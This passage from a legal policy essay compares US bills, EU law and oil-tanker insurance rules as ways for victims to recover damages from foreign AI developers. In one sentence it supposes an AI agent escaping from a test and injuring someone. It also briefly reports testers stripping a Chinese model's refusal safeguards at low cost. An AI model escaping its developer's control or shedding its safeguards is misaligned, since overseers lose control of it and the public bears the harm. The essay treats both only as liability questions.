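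Section 302 would not help the Texan who used Talkie. MiniMax runs the chatbot itself, and the only other deployer is the Texan. Apple distributes the app without using or operating it, so it is probably not a deployer. The section would help people harmed by an American business's use of a foreign model, but people who use foreign chatbots directly would still have to collect from the developer.

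Holding deployers liable also doesn't help when the deployer is a criminal. The House chairmen, citing public reports, wrote that in late September and early October 2026 an attacker deployed a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The bill that Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced in October would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking, Graham reported, but a criminal abroad may be as hard to arrest as to sue.

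### An agent who receives the papers

Title IV of the AI LEAD Act applies specifically to foreign developers. Before making a system available in the United States, a foreign developer must designate an agent for service of process (section 401). The agent must be a permanent resident of the United States and accept the role in writing. The developer must send the Attorney General its own name and address and the agent's, and report any change within 15 days. The Attorney General publishes a register of the agents (section 403).

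A registered agent would have saved the film studios months in their case against MiniMax. It could also help a victim who later asks a Chinese court to enforce a judgment, because a developer that chose its own agent would have trouble arguing that it was improperly served.

But the bill does not require the agent to hold any of the developer's money, carry insurance or pay the judgment. It also does not treat the appointment of an agent as consent to jurisdiction. Congress might be able to add such a provision, since in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023) the Supreme Court allowed Pennsylvania to treat a railway company's registration to do business there as consent to be sued there.

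A developer that fails to designate an agent "may not deploy any covered product in the United States", and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the ban (section 402). This is a serious threat to a company that sells subscriptions to Americans, but it has almost no force against open weights. Even if a court ordered Alibaba to stop deploying Qwen, Title IV would not forbid Airbnb to use the copies it already has.

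Registration could even leave a victim worse off. If the developer of the Ohio retailer's model stays unregistered and outside the court's jurisdiction, the retailer pays the homeowners $40 million, provided it is large or well insured. If the developer registers, answers the lawsuit and loses, the court has already dismissed the retailer, and the homeowners might collect only a tenth of the judgment, or $4 million. Congress could prevent this by requiring a bond or an insurance policy along with the agent's name.

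### Where the bill stands

As of mid-2026, the latest recorded action on the AI LEAD Act was its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2937*. Two more senators, the Democrat Peter Welch and the independent Angus King, became cosponsors in March, according to PolicyRisk. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Durbin is retiring at the same time, so another senator would have to reintroduce it.

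The AI LEAD Act's main provisions could survive inside a larger bill. On 18 March 2026 the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, whose full title spells out TRUMP AMERICA AI. Title VII has almost the same headings as the AI LEAD Act, including a special rule for deployers and the registration of foreign developers' agents. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the law firm Barnes & Thornburg described it that spring in *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years. App stores and free repositories would then lose their best defence against lawsuits over foreign models, a defence the AI LEAD Act alone would leave in place.

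### The ARCH Act's exemption for everyone but developers

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The bill would declare the development of frontier AI abnormally dangerous, the legal category that includes blasting with dynamite. A frontier developer would then be strictly liable if its model caused a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

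The bill adds up the deaths and injuries that a single developer's models cause over any 12 months, so a chatbot that caused two deaths a week would pass the threshold within a year. Most individual victims would still fall outside the law. The Texan, for example, could use it only if Talkie had also injured hundreds of other people.

Deployers, app builders, distributors, cloud hosts, ordinary users and universities are exempt unless they are themselves frontier developers or closely tied to one. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute argues that small companies can do little to test or fix the models they build on, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto them. The ARCH Act would void contracts that make anyone else cover a frontier developer's liability.

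That is a good argument when the developer is OpenAI, but when the developer is in Hangzhou, the exemption removes the defendants most likely to have assets that plaintiffs can reach. An American company also takes on no liability under the Act by choosing a Chinese model, while American developers must price in strict liability. The ARCH Act would therefore widen the foreign developer's price advantage, whereas the AI LEAD Act would narrow it.

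The exemption covers only liability under the ARCH Act, so a victim could still sue a deployer for negligence, and a state that passed the Act would not protect deployers from a federal law like the AI LEAD Act. The definition of a frontier developer also includes companies under common control if the same managers run the AI work day to day. A foreign group's American subsidiary could then owe the whole loss without the victim having to pierce the corporate veil, which would help if the subsidiary is well funded.

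Under its nexus clause, the ARCH Act applies if the catastrophe harmed a resident of the state or partly happened there, or if someone deployed, sold or accessed the model there. If Ohio passed the Act, it would cover even a catastrophe in France, provided that people in Ohio had used the model that caused it. An Ohio court would still need jurisdiction over the developer, and because the claim would arise under state law, the court could count only the developer's contacts with Ohio.

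A developer that releases an open-weight model would be strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by the model or anything derived from it. Bot Mutiny recounts that in 2026 testers reduced the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. After that result, Zhipu would struggle to argue that misuse by someone who had removed the safeguards was unforeseeable. A victim might therefore have a strong case against Zhipu but still fail to bring the company into an Ohio court or collect damages from it. By contrast, Meta, which has also released open-weight models, could expect to pay in full under the same clause.

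### Models copied from American ones

In a technique called distillation, an AI developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale. The House chairmen wrote that some of the developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to get the answers.

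The ARCH Act makes every frontier developer in a model's "chain of development" jointly and severally liable, and the chain includes the developer of any base model from which the harmful one was distilled. The bill does not distinguish between authorised and unauthorised distillation. Suppose a Chinese laboratory secretly distils an American company's model and publishes the result, and a hacker uses it to cause $2 billion of damage. If a jury finds the American company 5% responsible, its share is $100 million, but the victims can collect the full $2 billion from it. The company must then try to recover the other $1.9 billion from the Chinese laboratory.

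As a safeguard, the bill excludes from the chain anyone whose contribution was so remote that "no reasonable factfinder" could treat it as a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm for the law to attach liability. The American company would argue that it never released the copied model, that the laboratory obtained its answers by fraud and that the hacker's crime came between its own work and the damage. Courts often hold that someone else's deliberate wrongdoing breaks the chain of causation, but they are less likely to do so if the defendant should have foreseen it. After the government's warning, American developers would have trouble arguing that distillation was unforeseeable.

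The outcome would depend largely on what the laboratory copied. If it used the American model's answers to teach its own model to write exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws), the link to the hack is fairly direct. If it copied general conversation and trained the hacking skills separately, the American company should usually win. But the safeguard removes only clear cases, so a disputed one would go to a jury with the full $2 billion at stake.

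One argument for making American developers pay is that they can detect and block suspicious accounts, and liability would give them another reason to do so. They already have a strong commercial reason, though, since distillation helps their competitors. The bill's drafters could exclude unauthorized distillation, or make the original developer liable for only its own share. They could also keep full liability for a developer that knew about the copying and did nothing.

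### A threshold of 10^26 operations

To be a frontier developer under the ARCH Act, a company must control a model capable of causing a catastrophe and must have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold is in square brackets in the bill, so each state can choose its own.

According to data that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than that.

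Those largest models matter because the bill's threshold applies to the company. If Anthropic has ever done a training run above 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer, and the Act also covers its smaller models if they are dangerous enough. The Institute describes the law more narrowly in its summary, as covering only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models would not be covered under that version, but a court would follow the text of the bill.

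A company that has never carried out such a large run is outside the Act however dangerous its models are. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, gives a sense of the numbers. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

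That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. V3 is old and later Chinese models have probably used more computation, but a laboratory could use thirty times as much as V3 did and still be just below the threshold. The threshold is therefore more likely to cover the American companies that spend the most on computing than efficient developers abroad.

Combined with the rule on distillation, the threshold could produce a strange result. Training by distillation takes less computation, so a laboratory that copies an American model is more likely to stay below 10^26 operations. It would then not be a frontier developer, and only frontier developers can be part of the chain of development. The American company might be the only one in the chain, in which case it would owe the full $2 billion and have no right under the Act to recover any of it from the laboratory that copied its model and released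 the copy.

### The Institute's other bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* avoids some of these problems. A company counts as a frontier developer if it passes the computing threshold or controls a sufficiently dangerous model, so the bill can cover a developer even if its training run was small. The bill treats frontier models as products, which would settle a question courts have left open, and liability does not require a catastrophe. If a model is defective, distributors and deployers can be jointly and severally liable with the developer. Distributors include companies that host models for others in the course of business, which would cover Hugging Face.

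| | AI LEAD Act | ARCH Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of law | Federal | State | State |
| Harm covered | Physical, financial, reputational or emotional | Catastrophes only | Harm from a defective frontier model |
| Developers covered | All | Those with a dangerous model and a run above 10^26 operations | Those with either |
| Can a deployer pay for an absent foreign developer? | Yes, even if blameless | No | Yes, if its own conduct was a proximate cause |
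| Can a free repository? | Probably not, unless it runs the model | No | Yes, on the same terms as a deployer |

A victim could still have trouble collecting the whole loss from a deployer. Each defendant is jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. A victim would argue that a deployer that helped cause the harm owes all of it, while the deployer would argue that "to the extent" limits its liability to its own share. If a court agreed with a deployer that was 30% responsible, the victim would have to recover the other 70% from the foreign developer or lose it.

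The bill would make it easier to prove that an absent developer's model was defective. Developers would have to keep records of their testing, safety measures and incidents for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce them, as a Chinese developer that ignored the lawsuit would, a court could assume that the records would have counted against it. The same assumption could hurt an American deployer, because its liability also depends on the model being defective and it is unlikely to have the developer's records.

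If a state passed both of the Institute's bills, victims of a catastrophe involving a Chinese model could sue an American deployer or repository under the product liability bill, despite the exemption in the ARCH Act. But they would have to prove that the model was defective, which the ARCH Act was meant to make unnecessary.

Congress may prevent states from passing either. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block a model could reach foreign developers in a way that state liability law does not, at least if the government also ordered American hosts to stop offering it.

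## The EU Product Liability Directive and manufacturers outside the Union

The American bills are only proposals, but the European Union already has a law on liability for defective products from abroad. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, extends strict liability to software, including AI, and makes some businesses inside the Union liable alongside a foreign manufacturer. The list of those businesses suits physical goods, so someone who subscribes to a Chinese chatbot or downloads a free model may have no such business to sue.

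The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that enter the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the old directive covered only products from before that date, so neither would have applied to an app launched on 9 December. The Union corrected the date in May 2026, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes. Models already on the European market stay under the old rules, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules treat software as a product. If a developer later changes such a model substantially, it counts as a new product.

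### Who is liable under Article 8

Article 8 first makes the manufacturer liable, wherever it is based. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or sells it under their own name or trademark. The maker of a defective component is liable too. AI developers count as manufacturers under the recitals, the explanatory notes that open the directive, so Alibaba could be liable for a Qwen model inside another company's app.

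If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are also liable to the victim, even if they did nothing wrong. The importer is whoever first puts the product on the EU market. The authorised representative is a person or firm in the Union with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer.

A fulfilment service provider can be held liable only if there is no importer in the Union and no authorised representative. This is a business that offers at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. Amazon stored and shipped the Hong Kong battery that burned Angela Bolger, so a European in her position could sue it as a fulfilment service provider without arguing about whether it was a "seller".

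If the victim cannot identify any of these businesses in the Union, they can ask a distributor to name either one of them or the distributor that supplied it with the product. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable. The same rule applies to an online platform where consumers buy from traders, but only if an average consumer would think the platform or someone under its control was providing the product.

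A victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the liable parties, and a contract can't take that right away. The defendant's location within the EU also makes little difference. A Portuguese judgment against an Austrian importer is enforceable in Austria without a separate recognition procedure. The American homeowners who sued Taishan, by contrast, had no treaty to rely on in China.

Article 8(5) allows, but does not require, EU countries to compensate victims who still get nothing because nobody on the list can be held liable, or because those who are liable are insolvent or no longer exist. The money would come from a special fund, preferably not at taxpayers' expense. Victims of a solvent developer in Hangzhou that loses a lawsuit and refuses to pay would probably not qualify, because the developer is liable, still exists and is able to pay. A country could still help them through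 its own scheme outside the directive.

### Proving that a model was defective

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. Article 10 lets a court presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence the court has told it to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that type of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the damage is typical of the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.

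Under another presumption, aimed at complicated products, a victim who faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link need only show that the defect or the link is likely. One example in the recitals is a claim that would require the victim to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The Directive's presumptions help claimants most against a defendant who can pay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an injury is worth €1 million and the presumptions raise the chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7. Against a developer selling online from abroad, where the chance of establishing jurisdiction is 0.9 and the claimant could collect 10% of any judgment, the expected payment rises from €36,000 to €63,000. Against a European company that is certain to face the court and could pay 80% of the judgment, it rises from €320,000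 to €560,000.

That European company may know little about how the foreign developer trained the model. The company has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so a court shouldn't presume a defect just because the developer's records are in China. But the victim could argue that the missing records make the defect excessively difficult to prove.

Defendants can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. This "development risk" defence is narrower for AI than it sounds, because it depends on whether anyone could have discovered the problem, not whether anyone could have fixed it. Every developer knows that chatbots invent facts, so the defence should fail there, though it might succeed for a dangerous behaviour that no test had revealed. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*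 (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) compares the laws and bills of several countries. Most of these countries keep the defence, but Finland's draft leaves it out.

Someone harmed by following a chatbot's medical advice faces a harder problem, because the directive's recitals say that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not strictly liable for a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer would compare its chatbot to the column. The victim would answer that the newspaper only printed someone's advice, while the chatbot generated its own, and that the recitals hold manufacturers responsible for products they design to be capable of unexpected behaviour. No court has yet decided the point, but Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability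 for Consumer Damages* gives a chatbot that induces a user to self-harm as an example of what the directive covers.

### A European company's app on a foreign model

Suppose a company in Milan builds a symptom checker on a free Qwen model and sells it under its own name. The app tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. If the app counts as defective, the company is liable as its manufacturer, even if the defect is in the Qwen component, so the victim doesn't need to sue Alibaba, Qwen's developer.

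Large companies are doing the same thing. Siemens is integrating Qwen into its software for managing industrial products, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Unlike Siemens, many app makers can't pay a large judgment. Alex Januschewsky, an Austrian communications professional who builds software with Anthropic's Claude Code, was about to test an email app with outside users when the directive took effect. In *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Januschewsky considers the directive more important than the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, for small firms that make their own software. The directive doesn't require any of these companies to carry insurance.

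After paying the victim, the Milan company can try to recover the money from Alibaba, but only under national law. The ban on contractual exclusions protects only the injured person, so Alibaba could rely on the disclaimer in its licence against the company. If Alibaba's release counts as non-commercial open source, Alibaba isn't liable under the directive. The company would have a better chance of recovering money from a European supplier such as France's Mistral, which has assets nearby. That gives it a reason to pay somewhat more for Mistral's model, much as the AI LEAD Act would give an American retailer a reason to avoid a free Chinese model.

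However, Article 8 covers fewer businesses than the American bill's rule for deployers. A hotel that uses the Milan company's chatbot to answer guests is a customer and isn't on the list. It would become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the chatbot and then put the new version to commercial use.

### A subscription from a foreign website

A company in Hangzhou provides DeepSeek's chatbot directly, according to DeepSeek's privacy policy (2026). Users of Z.ai, the international service of the Chinese developer Zhipu, contract with a "PTE.LTD" company, the Singaporean form of private company, under its *Terms of Use* (2026). A European who subscribes on such a website deals directly with the foreign group, so there is no separate importer. There is also no fulfilment service provider, because nobody stores or ships anything. Unless the developer has an authorised representative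 in the Union, the victim has no local defendant.

If the user got the app from Apple's store, the victim could ask Apple to name a liable business in Europe. Apple would reply that it only runs a platform and that the store shows DeepSeek as the developer, so no average consumer would think the app was Apple's. A court might instead treat Apple as an ordinary distributor, since the definition of a distributor covers anyone in the supply chain who makes a product available, even for free. Apple would then have a month to name a liable business in Europe, but there may not be one.

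An American developer can be easier to reach than a Chinese one. OpenAI provides ChatGPT to users in the EU through an Irish company, which could be liable as an importer and is in any case subject to European courts. DeepSeek has no European establishment. When Italy's data protection authority questioned it in January 2025, DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy, according to Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026). The authority rejected this because Italians were using the service. A court would probably reject it too, but the victim would then have to collect damages from a company outside the EU.

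French, Italian and Spanish citizens are better placed than Americans to get a civil judgment recognized in China, because their countries have treaties with China on recognizing each other's judgments and they don't have to depend on reciprocity. Germany has no such treaty.

### Free weights

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading it to an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market, unless the upload is part of a commercial activity. The recitals describe software as commercial if it is supplied in exchange for money, or for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software.

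A university that publishes a model is probably exempt, but Alibaba's position is less clear. The company collects no money or data when someone downloads Qwen and runs it at home. But the directive covers products that businesses give away, such as promotional samples. Alibaba sells cloud services on which customers run Qwen, so a victim would argue that the free model advertises the paid service.

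If the victim wins that argument, Alibaba is liable but still in China. The victim might then turn to the repository, Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris. If Hugging Face counts as a distributor, it would have a month to name a liable business in the Union, and there might not be one. It couldn't avoid liability by naming its supplier either, because that supplier must be another distributor, and Hugging Face got the model from the manufacturer. Hugging Face would argue that it only hosts other people's files, and EU law shields hosts from much liability. It would probably win, but the question is open, and if it failed it would be liable for the victim's whole loss.

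A private person who downloads a model's weights and changes them isn't liable under the directive, because they don't supply or use the model commercially. A neighbour injured by the changed model could still sue them for negligence.

| How the model reaches the victim | Defendant in the EU | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| European company's app | The company, as manufacturer | Whether it can afford to pay |
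| Subscription from a foreign website | A representative or subsidiary, if there is one | Whether an app store counts as a distributor |
| Free weights, run at home | Possibly nobody | Whether the release is commercial, and whether the repository is a distributor |

### The representative required by the AI Act

The AI Act could supply the missing defendant within the EU. Under Article 54, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose AI model on the market there. The representative must do more than receive mail for the developer (Slaughter and May, 2026). It has to check that the developer has drawn up the model's technical documentation and met its other duties, keep the documentation for ten years, and answer to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models.

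A developer can place a model on the market without opening an office or charging anyone. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's guidelines say a developer does so by offering the model through an app store or cloud service, or by uploading it to a public repository.

The Product Liability Directive defines an authorised representative as someone with a manufacturer's written mandate to act for it on specified tasks. Article 54 doesn't mention compensation, but it requires such a mandate. The directive's recitals refer to representatives appointed under EU legislation and give product safety law as an example. On a plain reading, a foreign developer's representative is therefore strictly liable for the developer's defective model. The representative would object that it agreed to keep documents about a model, not to guarantee the chatbot built on it.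 A court might accept this objection if the mandate covered only the model and the fault lay elsewhere in the chatbot, but the directive makes no such distinction.

Suing the representative could also help a victim get evidence, because a defendant must disclose what it has and the representative has a copy of the technical documentation. The agent under the AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would only receive lawsuits and would owe the victim nothing.

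The representative may not be able to pay much, however. A firm with €1 million in assets might represent a foreign developer for €10,000 a year and face a 2% chance each year of a €5 million claim. Because the firm can lose only what it has, its expected loss is €20,000 a year rather than €100,000, but that is still twice its fee. A sensible firm would charge more, refuse the client, or demand that the developer deposit money or buy insurance. Deposits would bring some of the developer's money within reach of European courts, but neither law requires representatives to demand them.

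Article 54 also requires the representative to end the mandate if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the AI Act. A victim injured after that could lose the local defendant because of the developer's suspected breach. The directive has no rule on whether a former representative stays liable for models the developer released while the mandate was in force.

#### The exception for open models

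A developer doesn't need a representative for a model it releases under a free and open-source licence, if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 by the estimate above, about a third of the threshold. Developers of larger open models need a representative, so the exception matters most for small and older models. Someone harmed by one of those models could have no representative, importer or fulfilment provider to claim against.

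#### Who has appointed one

There is no public confirmation that any Chinese developer has appointed a representative under Article 54. Prighter, an Austrian firm that sells this service, says it already serves hundreds of non-EU organisations under data protection law, which has its own requirement for a representative, and under similar rules.

DeepSeek appointed a data protection representative only in late May 2025, almost five months late, according to IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. Pulse-Z's *Too much data, too little protection* says that the representative is Prighter's EU subsidiary in Vienna and that DeepSeek acted under pressure from the Greek regulator. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) describes the requirement to appoint a representative as an important enforcement tool. Someone injured by DeepSeek's chatbot could try suing the Vienna firm, since it too has a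 written mandate for specified tasks. But those tasks concern personal data rather than product safety, so this argument is much weaker than the one about Article 54.

More developers may appoint representatives, because the Commission can now punish those who don't comply. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent out its first requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Prighter's founder, Mätzler, says they show that the office expects developers to have a representative by now. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that the known recipients include OpenAI, Anthropic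 and Meta. A developer with no European assets could ignore a fine, as Clearview has done, so losing the market would be a more serious threat.

### Harm the directive leaves out

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, such as savings lost by following a chatbot's investment advice. It also does not cover defamation, discrimination or breaches of privacy.

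The directive excludes property used only for work. If an AI system that controls the heating starts a fire in a dentist's house, the dentist can claim for the furniture but not for the dental equipment. The limit is stricter for data, where any professional use rules out a claim. A company can still get money indirectly. For example, a health insurer that pays for the victim's treatment may be able to take over the claim and sue the importer or representative.

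Anyone the directive leaves out can still sue under national law, for example for negligence. But they must then usually prove that the defendant was at fault, and they cannot rely on Article 8's list of local defendants. An importer that was not careless would have a good defence.

A developer can also avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market. This defence could excuse a developer whose agent escapes from a test and injures somebody, even though an escaped agent may be more dangerous than anything the developer sells.

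### Countries that missed the deadline

EU countries have to turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so by late summer, according to Reed Smith. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany's Bundestag scheduled its vote on the new product liability law for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed it that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new German rules cover apps and AI from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, where the firm that represents DeepSeek is based in Vienna, the government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

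The delay matters to victims because a directive alone doesn't let one private party sue another. Someone in Spain injured by a new AI app on 10 December may have to rely on the old law and argue that software is a product. The old law has no rule making a foreign developer's representative liable. If the victim loses because Spain was late, they may be able to claim compensation from the Spanish state, so taxpayers could pay for a foreign developer's mistake.

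Even countries that transpose the directive on time will have different rules. Denmark plans to keep its own rule that makes distributors liable unless they can show they were not at fault. According to Freeman and colleagues, a Danish distributor would also be liable for negligence by companies further up the supply chain. A Danish firm reselling a Chinese model could then be liable even after naming an importer in Germany. The directive generally forbids countries from going further than it does, but Denmark argues that its rule is a separate kind of liability. Reed Smith expects distributors to contest this.

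### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases where the victim must prove fault. It did so partly because the "black box" nature of AI makes it hard to show who was careless and how that caused the harm. According to a proposal document published by the Council of the EU, the Commission also feared that 27 countries would each write their own rules and raise costs for small firms. The directive would have helped victims obtain evidence about risky AI systems and let courts presume a causal link in some cases. Covington & Burling described suggestions to extend it to other software and to cover discrimination, professional property and purely financial loss.

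The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued in the European Parliament about bringing it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay. She wants a law that also covers AI testing and development.

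Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force, and that more regulation was the wrong answer. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had also said the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. But Uuk named Axel Voss, a German from Kokalari's political group, among the members who see gaps in the law.

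Van Sparrentak's charger example supports the Product Liability Directive more than it supports a new law, since the directive will already treat a defective app that injures someone much like a defective charger. Her point about testing is stronger, because a manufacturer can avoid liability under the directive if it never put the product on the market. Kokalari is right that the AI Act gives regulators real power over foreign developers, especially the power to restrict a model. But any fines go to public budgets, and the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation.

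Reviving the 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would do little about developers who are out of reach. Claimants would find it easier to win against DeepSeek or OpenAI in a European court, but the proposal had no equivalent of Article 8 of the Product Liability Directive, so no importer or representative would have to pay in the developer's place. A European business sued for its own careless use of a foreign model would be affected much sooner.

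## Oil tankers and insurance as a condition of entering port

Neither the EU's Product Liability Directive nor the AI LEAD Act requires foreign developers to carry insurance. Oil tankers have had to carry it for about fifty years, because collecting from a shipowner can be as hard as collecting from any AI company. Many tankers belong to companies that own nothing else, so if the ship sinks, the company has no assets left to pay claims.

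In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker owned by a Bermuda company, hit rocks off Cornwall and spilled most of its cargo of about 120,000 tons of crude oil. The owner asked an American court to limit its liability to the value of what was left of the ship, a lifeboat worth $50. The British government was able to pursue the company by arresting a sister ship when it called at Singapore. In 1969 the owner settled with Britain and France for £3 million, and governments agreed on the first version of the Civil Liability Convention.

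### The Civil Liability Convention

The current version dates from 1992 and is reproduced in *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), a booklet from the IOPC Funds, the intergovernmental funds that compensate victims of tanker spills. Article III makes the ship's registered owner strictly liable for pollution damage. The owner can avoid liability only by proving one of a few defences, such as an act of war, an exceptional natural disaster or deliberate damage by a third party. Victims can't sue the crew, the manager or the company that chartered the ship, unless the party they sue caused the damage intentionally or recklessly. Victims therefore have one main defendant, and insurers need to price only one party's liability.

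Article V caps what the owner owes for each spill, in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth roughly $1.40. For ships above 5,000 gross tons:

limit = 4.51 million + 631 × (gross tonnage − 5,000), up to 89.77 million SDR

The liability cap for a tanker of 80,000 gross tons is about 51.8 million SDR, or roughly $70 million. An owner who causes damage intentionally or recklessly loses the cap, but the insurer's liability stays capped, so the insurer always knows the largest claim it could face.

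Under Article VII, a ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance or another guarantee up to the cap, and a certificate to prove it. The country where the ship is registered (the flag state) issues the certificate after checking the insurance or guarantee. A ship from a country outside the Convention can get a certificate from any member country. An insurer that wants to cancel early must normally give the authorities three months' notice.

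Article VII also lets victims sue the insurer directly. Without this right, victims of a bankrupt owner could go unpaid, because shipowners' liability policies commonly reimburse the owner only after the owner has paid the victim. When sued directly, the insurer can't use the owner's bankruptcy as a defence, or most other defences it would have against the owner, such as unpaid premiums. It can still refuse to pay if the owner caused the spill by wilful misconduct.

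Members of the Convention must require this cover from any ship entering or leaving their ports, "wherever registered". A country can stay out of the Convention, but its shipowners still need insurance to deliver oil to a member. The foreign owner buys the policy before any accident, when refusing would mean losing access to members' ports.

The Convention also removes most of the obstacles that the drywall plaintiffs faced. Victims sue in the country where the damage occurred, and every other member must enforce the judgment unless there was fraud or the defendant had no fair chance to respond. Member governments, including China's, waive immunity for any commercial tankers they own. CNBM Group used an immunity defence to get out of the drywall litigation.

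### The American certificate

The United States never joined the Convention. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which requires a certificate of financial responsibility. Under *33 USC 2716*, most ships over 300 gross tons need one to use American ports and waters, as do ships of any size that transfer oil offshore for delivery to the United States. The US Coast Guard's *Financial Responsibility—Vessels; Superseded Pollution Funds* (2021) extended the requirement to all tank vessels over 100 gross tons from January 2022.

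A shipowner can qualify with insurance, a surety bond, a guarantee or a letter of credit, or by showing that it can pay claims itself. Only a bonding company authorised to do business in the United States can issue the bond. Under Coast Guard regulations, an owner that insures itself must hold enough working capital and net worth in the United States, so assets held abroad would not count. The regulations also require the operator and the guarantor to name a US agent to accept lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act would also require a foreign developer to name an agent, but it would not require proof that the developer can pay claims.

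Victims can sue the guarantor directly, up to the amount it guaranteed. In 1994 the established shipowners' insurers refused to act as guarantors, both because they objected to these direct suits and because they feared state laws, which can impose higher liability or omit the federal caps. Some in the industry predicted that tankers would stop coming, but new specialist companies sold the guarantees and the oil kept arriving. A legislature considering something similar for AI should probably discount insurers' early statements that they will never offer the cover, at least if the amount is capped.

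The United States can turn away a ship without a certificate or hold it in port, and can seize it if it is already in American waters. The US Coast Guard's *About Vessel Certification* also lists fines of up to $44,539 a day. The Coast Guard issues the certificates itself, in electronic form according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), so it can check its own records instead of relying on another government's document. Under the Convention, a port has to accept certificates issued by other member countries. If it doubts that the insurer could pay, it can ask to consult the issuing country.

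### The *Hebei Spirit*

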